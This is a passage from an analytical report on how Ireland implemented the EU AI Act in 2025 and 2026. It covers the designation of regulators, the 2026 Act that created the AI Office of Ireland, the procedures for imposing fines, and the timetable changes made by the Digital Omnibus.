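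The July instrument named no market surveillance authority for a private employer's CV-screening tool, although hiring is a high-risk use under point 4 of Annex III. The schedule covers only Annex I products, and neither part of Regulation 4 applies to an ordinary employer. The notifying authorities do not supervise systems in use, and the role of single point of contact carries no enforcement powers. The argument that the Minister was responsible by default is weak. Regulation 3 makes the Minister a competent authority without limiting the role to a sector, but the instrument never makes the Minister a market surveillance authority, and the General Scheme describes only an interim contact role.

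The government chose the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) for this case in September, but the WRC gained the role in law only through the 2026 amendment. The WRC's *WRC Role under EU AI Act* confirms that its remit includes tools that screen applications and rank candidates. The delay did little harm for ordinary CV screening, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. It mattered more for software that infers candidates' emotions from video interviews, because the Act had banned such software since February 2025.

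A rejected applicant who suspected discrimination could already complain to the Workplace Relations Commission under equality law. That route will remain important because, as the commission explains, a complaint under the AI Act can lead it to examine the AI system but cannot get the applicant compensation.

### Was Ireland among the first six?

The Department claimed in September 2025 that Ireland was one of the first six member states to designate its authorities, but did not name the other five. Independent and official counts broadly support the claim, though they measure different things.

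Pinto collected national laws and announcements up to 23 July 2025, two days before Burke signed the Designation Regulations. At that point 13 states had not announced any authorities, and only Denmark and Lithuania had completed the legal steps. Ireland was therefore the third state to complete them, unless another state acted in the same few days. Pinto wrote that only Denmark and Lithuania had designated their authorities in law by the 2 August deadline, but this omits Ireland's Regulations.

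The European Commission counted single points of contact instead. According to Kroet, its September list had seven states: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. A later version of the list, in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, still marked the last three as awaiting final adoption. Denmark was missing from both versions. Together, the two counts suggest that Ireland was one of about five states with settled designations, or one of eight if pending ones are included. "First six" is therefore a reasonable description, and Ireland would have qualified without the five extra authorities, because Article 70 requires only one authority of each kind.

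Many larger states were slower. Germany missed the deadline, Kroet (2025) reported in August. Pinto attributed the delays to disputes over which body should get which powers (as in France), slow legislatures (as in Luxembourg), and political events such as Germany's early election. Ireland avoided much of this by starting with the default authorities and using a ministerial instrument, which did not need a vote in parliament. This approach also helps explain why Ireland designated the authorities before they had full powers. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted only nine states that had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had partly done so, and six had designated none.

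Ireland also divided the work among an unusually large number of authorities. Pinto compared 14 national plans, some of them unofficial drafts, and found that each had between one and 13 market surveillance authorities, with half having three or fewer. Ireland's September list contained 13, matching the highest number in the comparison, although France later announced 17. Nine of the 14 states planned a single notifying authority, while Ireland had four.

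Ireland was closer to the majority in using its data protection authority, as nine of the 14 plans did. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had recommended that states use these authorities for high-risk systems and as the single point of contact. Ireland gave its Data Protection Commission part of the high-risk role but made a government minister the single point of contact. Every other contact on the European Commission's list is a regulator or a specialised agency.

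## The 2026 Act and the AI Office of Ireland (September 2025 to December 2026)

When the government announced its 15 authorities in September 2025, it also promised a new body to coordinate them. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) called it the National AI Office and said it would be the central authority for the AI Act in Ireland and host a regulatory sandbox. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025) gave the target date as 2 August 2026. The term "central authority" left the office's powers unclear, but by summer 2026 the government had settled on a body much closer to a secretariat than to a regulator that could overrule the others, though with some influence over how complaints and fines are handled.

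### From plan to statute

The government published the General Scheme on 4 February 2026, as RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) reported. The scheme made the AI Office of Ireland both the single point of contact and a market surveillance authority. According to the Institute of Directors Ireland's *Ireland Publishes Blueprint* (2026), the Office would also represent Ireland on the EU's AI Board, compile incident data and keep a central pool of technical experts to assess complex AI systems.

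The Bill that followed on 17 June dropped the General Scheme's proposals to make the Office a market surveillance authority and to introduce a funding levy. *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, highlights both changes.

The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, had little time to examine them. The lower house, the Dáil, finished its general debate on 24 June and all remaining stages on 30 June, and the upper house, the Seanad, finished its general debate on 1 July, according to the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). President Catherine Connolly signed the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) (the 2026 Act) on 21 July, 34 days after the Bill appeared. Legislators passed no amendments, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026),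 which called this somewhat unusual.

The speed shows in section 102, which refers to a finding "under section 100" that a person has not broken the rules. Section 100 is about the size of fines, and the drafters evidently meant section 99. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) also gave legislators a misleading account of the Bill. It said that the Minister for Enterprise would ultimately decide whether to dismiss the Office's chief executive. Section 28 gives that decision to the Office's board, which only has to take the Minister's views into account.

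Almost all of the 2026 Act came into operation on 31 July under the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026). The Office came into existence the same day, two days before the target.

Burke chose Paul Byrne as its first chief executive. Byrne came from the Medical Council, where he was responsible for education, innovation and AI, and had earlier worked at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, one of the regulators he now has to coordinate. Mary Doyle, a former deputy secretary general in the civil service, chairs the board of seven. The other members, whom the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) introduced, are:

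- Deirdre Ahern, a law professor, and Alan Smeaton, an emeritus professor of computing, both former members of the government's AI Advisory Council
- Siobhan Noble and Alessandra Sala, who hold senior AI posts at a financial services company and a digital media company
- Donal Rooney, an accountant and former finance director
- Michelle Kearney, the official who led the work of setting up the Office

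Kearney still works in the Department, which is awkward because the office is supposed to be independent of it, though she has only one of seven votes. The 2026 Act normally requires the Minister to pick board members from a list that the state's recruitment service recommends, but it allowed Burke to designate the first board directly.

### What the Office can and cannot do

Section 9 gives the Office six main functions. It coordinates the authorities "to encourage consistent implementation" of the AI Act, helps them share information and investigate jointly, and gives them access to technical and legal expertise. It also promotes AI innovation and literacy, raises public awareness, and advises the Minister on request.

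None of these functions allows the Office to give orders to a regulator. If ComReg and the Health and Safety Authority interpreted the same article differently, a company that makes wireless lift controls could get two conflicting answers. The Office could bring the two regulators together and find them an expert, but it could not order either of them to change its interpretation. Section 63 allows regulators to sign agreements that let one leave a case to another. They must publish any agreement they sign, but they are not obliged to sign one.

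Section 60 requires the sector authorities only to send the Office copies of certain reports and notifications. The Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026), produced with the law firm McCann FitzGerald, therefore overstated the Office's role when it called the Office the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland and said that the sector authorities report directly to it.

The Office is independent in its work, but section 11 lets the Minister direct it in writing to comply with government policy on AI. The Minister must put any direction before both houses. The power does not cover coordination, cooperation between authorities, access to expertise or the system for deciding fines. It appears to cover the Office's other functions, including innovation, public awareness, the register and the sandbox. A minister could therefore direct the Office to run its sandbox in line with an industrial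 policy, but not to treat a particular company leniently.

The Minister also has a less visible form of control through funding. The Office depends on whatever sums the Minister advances each year with the consent of the public expenditure minister, and it needs both ministers' approval to hire staff. A government that disliked the Office's work could severely underfund it without issuing a direction.

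Sections 42 to 46 add some more practical tasks:

- **Single point of contact.** The Office takes over this role from the Minister.
- **Register.** It must record banned AI practices found in Ireland, serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure.
- **Cooperation forum.** It must set up a forum where the authorities coordinate and exchange information.
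- **Sandbox.** It may set up one or more sandboxes, and the Minister may make regulations on who gets in and how they run. The Data Protection Commission must be involved where a sandbox uses personal data.

The register could become the best public evidence of how AI goes wrong in Ireland, if the public can see it. The 2026 Act requires an "accessible format" but does not specify who should have access. Freedom of information requests may not help much, because section 139 limits them to records about the general administration of the Office's functions.

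### The missing designation, and S.I. No. 405

Dropping the Office's designation as a market surveillance authority revived the conflict with Article 70(2) that the Minister's interim role had raised in 2025. William Fry warned that Ireland would not comply unless the Office obtained the designation. According to Matheson, the government intended to fix this by statutory instrument rather than by amending the Bill.

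S.I. No. 405 of 2026 amended the Designation Regulations with effect from 31 July, but the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said only that it designated "further bodies" as market surveillance authorities. These almost certainly include the five regulators that Burke added in September 2025, among them Coimisiún na Meán and the Workplace Relations Commission. Section 78 of the 2026 Act treats all five as authorities designated under those Regulations, and the 2025 version included none of them. It is less clear whether the instrument also covers the Office. Matheson, writing after the government announced Byrne's appointment on 30 July, still expected the Office to be designated "in the coming weeks".

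The designation matters for compliance with EU law but would not make the Office itself an enforcer. Inspectors can act only on AI products for which their own authority is designated, and the General Scheme had assigned the Office no sector. The Office is also not on the section 78 list of authorities that can seek fines.

The AI Office of Ireland does, however, influence enforcement by others through its handling of complaints. Anyone can complain to the Office about a breach of the AI Act, and the Office must assess the complaint and can pass it to the right regulator. This partly addresses the concern of respondents who worried in 2024 that people would not know where to complain. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which had nowhere to send its complaint about TikTok in 2025, could now send it to the Office, which could forward it to an Irish regulator or to the European AI Office.

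The right to complain is weak, though. Section 61 sets no deadline for an answer, allows a regulator to take no further action, and gives the complainant no appeal.

### How a suspected breach leads to a fine

For example, if an employer uses banned software to infer job candidates' emotions from video interviews and a candidate complains to the Office, the Office forwards the complaint to the Workplace Relations Commission.

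The commission appoints an authorised officer to investigate. The officer can enter the employer's premises, copy records and demand passwords, and can obtain samples of the software under a false identity if necessary. The officer needs the occupier's consent or a District Court warrant to enter a home.

If the officer reasonably suspects a breach of the ban, the quickest tool is a prohibition notice, which can order a product off the market and can take effect on receipt. The employer has seven working days to appeal to the District Court, and the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. Ignoring the notice is a crime punishable by a class A fine of up to €5,000 or up to six months in prison, but this is a small penalty for a large company. The officer's power to seize the product and the High Court's power to order the company to stop are probably more effective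 threats.

A fine takes much longer. The officer first serves a notice of suspected non-compliance, which sets out the evidence and invites a reply. If the officer still believes there was a breach, the case can go to an adjudicator, provided the commission agrees. The procedure then has five steps:

1. The Office assigns an independent adjudicator from a panel that it has nominated and the Minister has appointed.
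2. The employer gets at least 30 working days to make written submissions. The adjudicator holds an oral hearing only if there is a factual dispute that cannot be resolved without one.
3. The adjudicator decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether there was a breach and, after hearing from both sides on the amount, sets the fine.
4. The commission has 14 working days to respond. It may decline to adopt a finding against the employer if it is not satisfied that there was a breach, but it must accept a finding in the employer's favour.
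5. The employer has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not, the commission must ask the same court to confirm the decision, and the fine has no effect until the court does so.

In a confirmation hearing, the High Court accepts the adjudicator's findings of fact. It can refuse to confirm the decision only if a fundamental legal error is obvious from the record or the fine is manifestly too high.

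Section 105 takes its maximum fines from Article 99 of the AI Act. For a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%, and for giving authorities false information it is €7.5 million or 1%. Small companies face the lower of the two figures. Ireland capped fines on public bodies at €1 million, so a government department that used the same interview software would risk a far smaller fine than a large private employer.

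The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment described the system as "structured" and "proportionate", with independent adjudication and court oversight throughout. These safeguards are reasonable when a fine can reach tens of millions of euro, but they make it expensive for regulators to seek one. The authority pays the adjudicator a daily rate for every working day from assignment to decision and bears its own costs, while any fine goes to the Exchequer. A small regulator such as the Commission for Railway Regulation would need a strong reason to start a case against a company with a large legal budget, and many authorities will probably prefer to issue notices.

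Another concern is section 59, which covers requests by the nine fundamental rights bodies for tests of high-risk systems. Article 77 of the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to organise a test when one of these bodies requests it. Section 59 requires the authority to "consider" the request, and to organise testing if the authority itself has proposed that testing is needed. The EU rule prevails if the two conflict, but a reluctant regulator could use the Irish wording to justify refusing a request.

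### Different rules for the Central Bank and the consumer regulator

Two authorities do not use the adjudicators. The Central Bank follows its existing sanctions procedure under the Central Bank Act 1942, for example when a bank is accused of misusing AI in lending. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission gets a new procedure. Its investigator writes a report without recommending a fine, and a panel of at least three Commission members decides. Any member who ordered the investigation cannot sit on the panel.

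| | Authorities on the section 78 list | Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a fine | Outside adjudicator, whose finding the authority then adopts | Panel of the commission's own members | The bank, under its existing procedure |
| Court that confirms an unappealed fine | High Court | Circuit Court | Depends on the 1942 Act |
| Can fines cover banned practices? | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |

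The last row follows from a definition in section 134, which lists the articles whose breach the consumer regulator can investigate under its new procedure. The list omits Article 5, which contains the bans. This may be deliberate, because the General Scheme had given enforcement of the bans to other authorities. But the 2026 Act sets a ceiling for the regulator's fines on banned practices, which would be pointless if it could never impose any. If a toy robot manipulated children in a way that Article 5 forbids, the regulator could apparently stop its sale but not fine the manufacturer under the AI Act.

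### What the authorities could enforce from August 2026

The EU changed the timetable just as Ireland's system came into force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days after Connolly signed the 2026 Act. The table lists the new dates, from McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), alongside the dates that did not change.

| Rules | Apply from |
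|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty of providers to mark AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on AI tools that make non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
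| High-risk systems in Annex I products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Irish authorities could therefore enforce the original bans and most of the transparency duties from August 2026, but not the high-risk rules, which make up most of the work Ireland had assigned to them. The Health and Safety Authority has until August 2028 to acquire the AI expertise it told the Department it lacked. The Workplace Relations Commission now has the powers to close the CV-screening gap, but the high-risk rules for that software have been delayed until December 2027.

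The regulators that matter most for now are those responsible for bans and transparency, which under the General Scheme included Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission. The commencement order brought the 2026 Act into operation except for paragraphs (a) and (e) of the section 78 list, which name these two bodies. The Department gave no reason in its notice of the order.

Until a further order brings those paragraphs into force, neither regulator can refer a case to an adjudicator, so neither can obtain a fine under the 2026 Act. If an online platform in Coimisiún na Meán's remit hid the fact that its chatbot was a machine, the regulator could order it to comply and prosecute it for refusing, but could not obtain the €15 million penalty. Both regulators had rules to apply as soon as enforcement began. Several others could already obtain fines but had no high-risk rules to apply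 yet.

### Resources and the second Bill

William Fry expected funding for the sector regulators to be one of the main issues as the Bill went through the Oireachtas, because the levy had been dropped. The 2026 Act does not replace it with another source of income. This benefits companies, but the regulators must fund AI work from their existing budgets or persuade the government to increase them.

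Mondaq's *Ireland Publishes Blueprint for National AI Enforcement* (2026) warned in response to the General Scheme that companies working in several sectors could face several authorities, each with its own culture and approach to supervision. The government's answer was the Office. Smyth said Byrne's team would support a "coordinated and consistent approach" across the authorities. The Department also stressed that the 2026 Act adds nothing to companies' obligations under EU law. That is true of the rules themselves, but it does not address the worry about dealing with several regulators, and the Office can only persuade them to be consistent.

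The government promised further legislation for autumn 2026, partly to give effect to the Digital Omnibus. Ireland had fixed the text of its first Bill on 17 June, one day after the European Parliament approved the Omnibus and 12 days before the Council of the EU did. The new ban on sexual content and the duty to mark AI-generated material took effect on 2 December 2026. These rules apply directly in Ireland whether or not the second Bill has passed, but victims of "nudify" apps still need an Irish authority with a clear mandate and the power to punish the suppliers.
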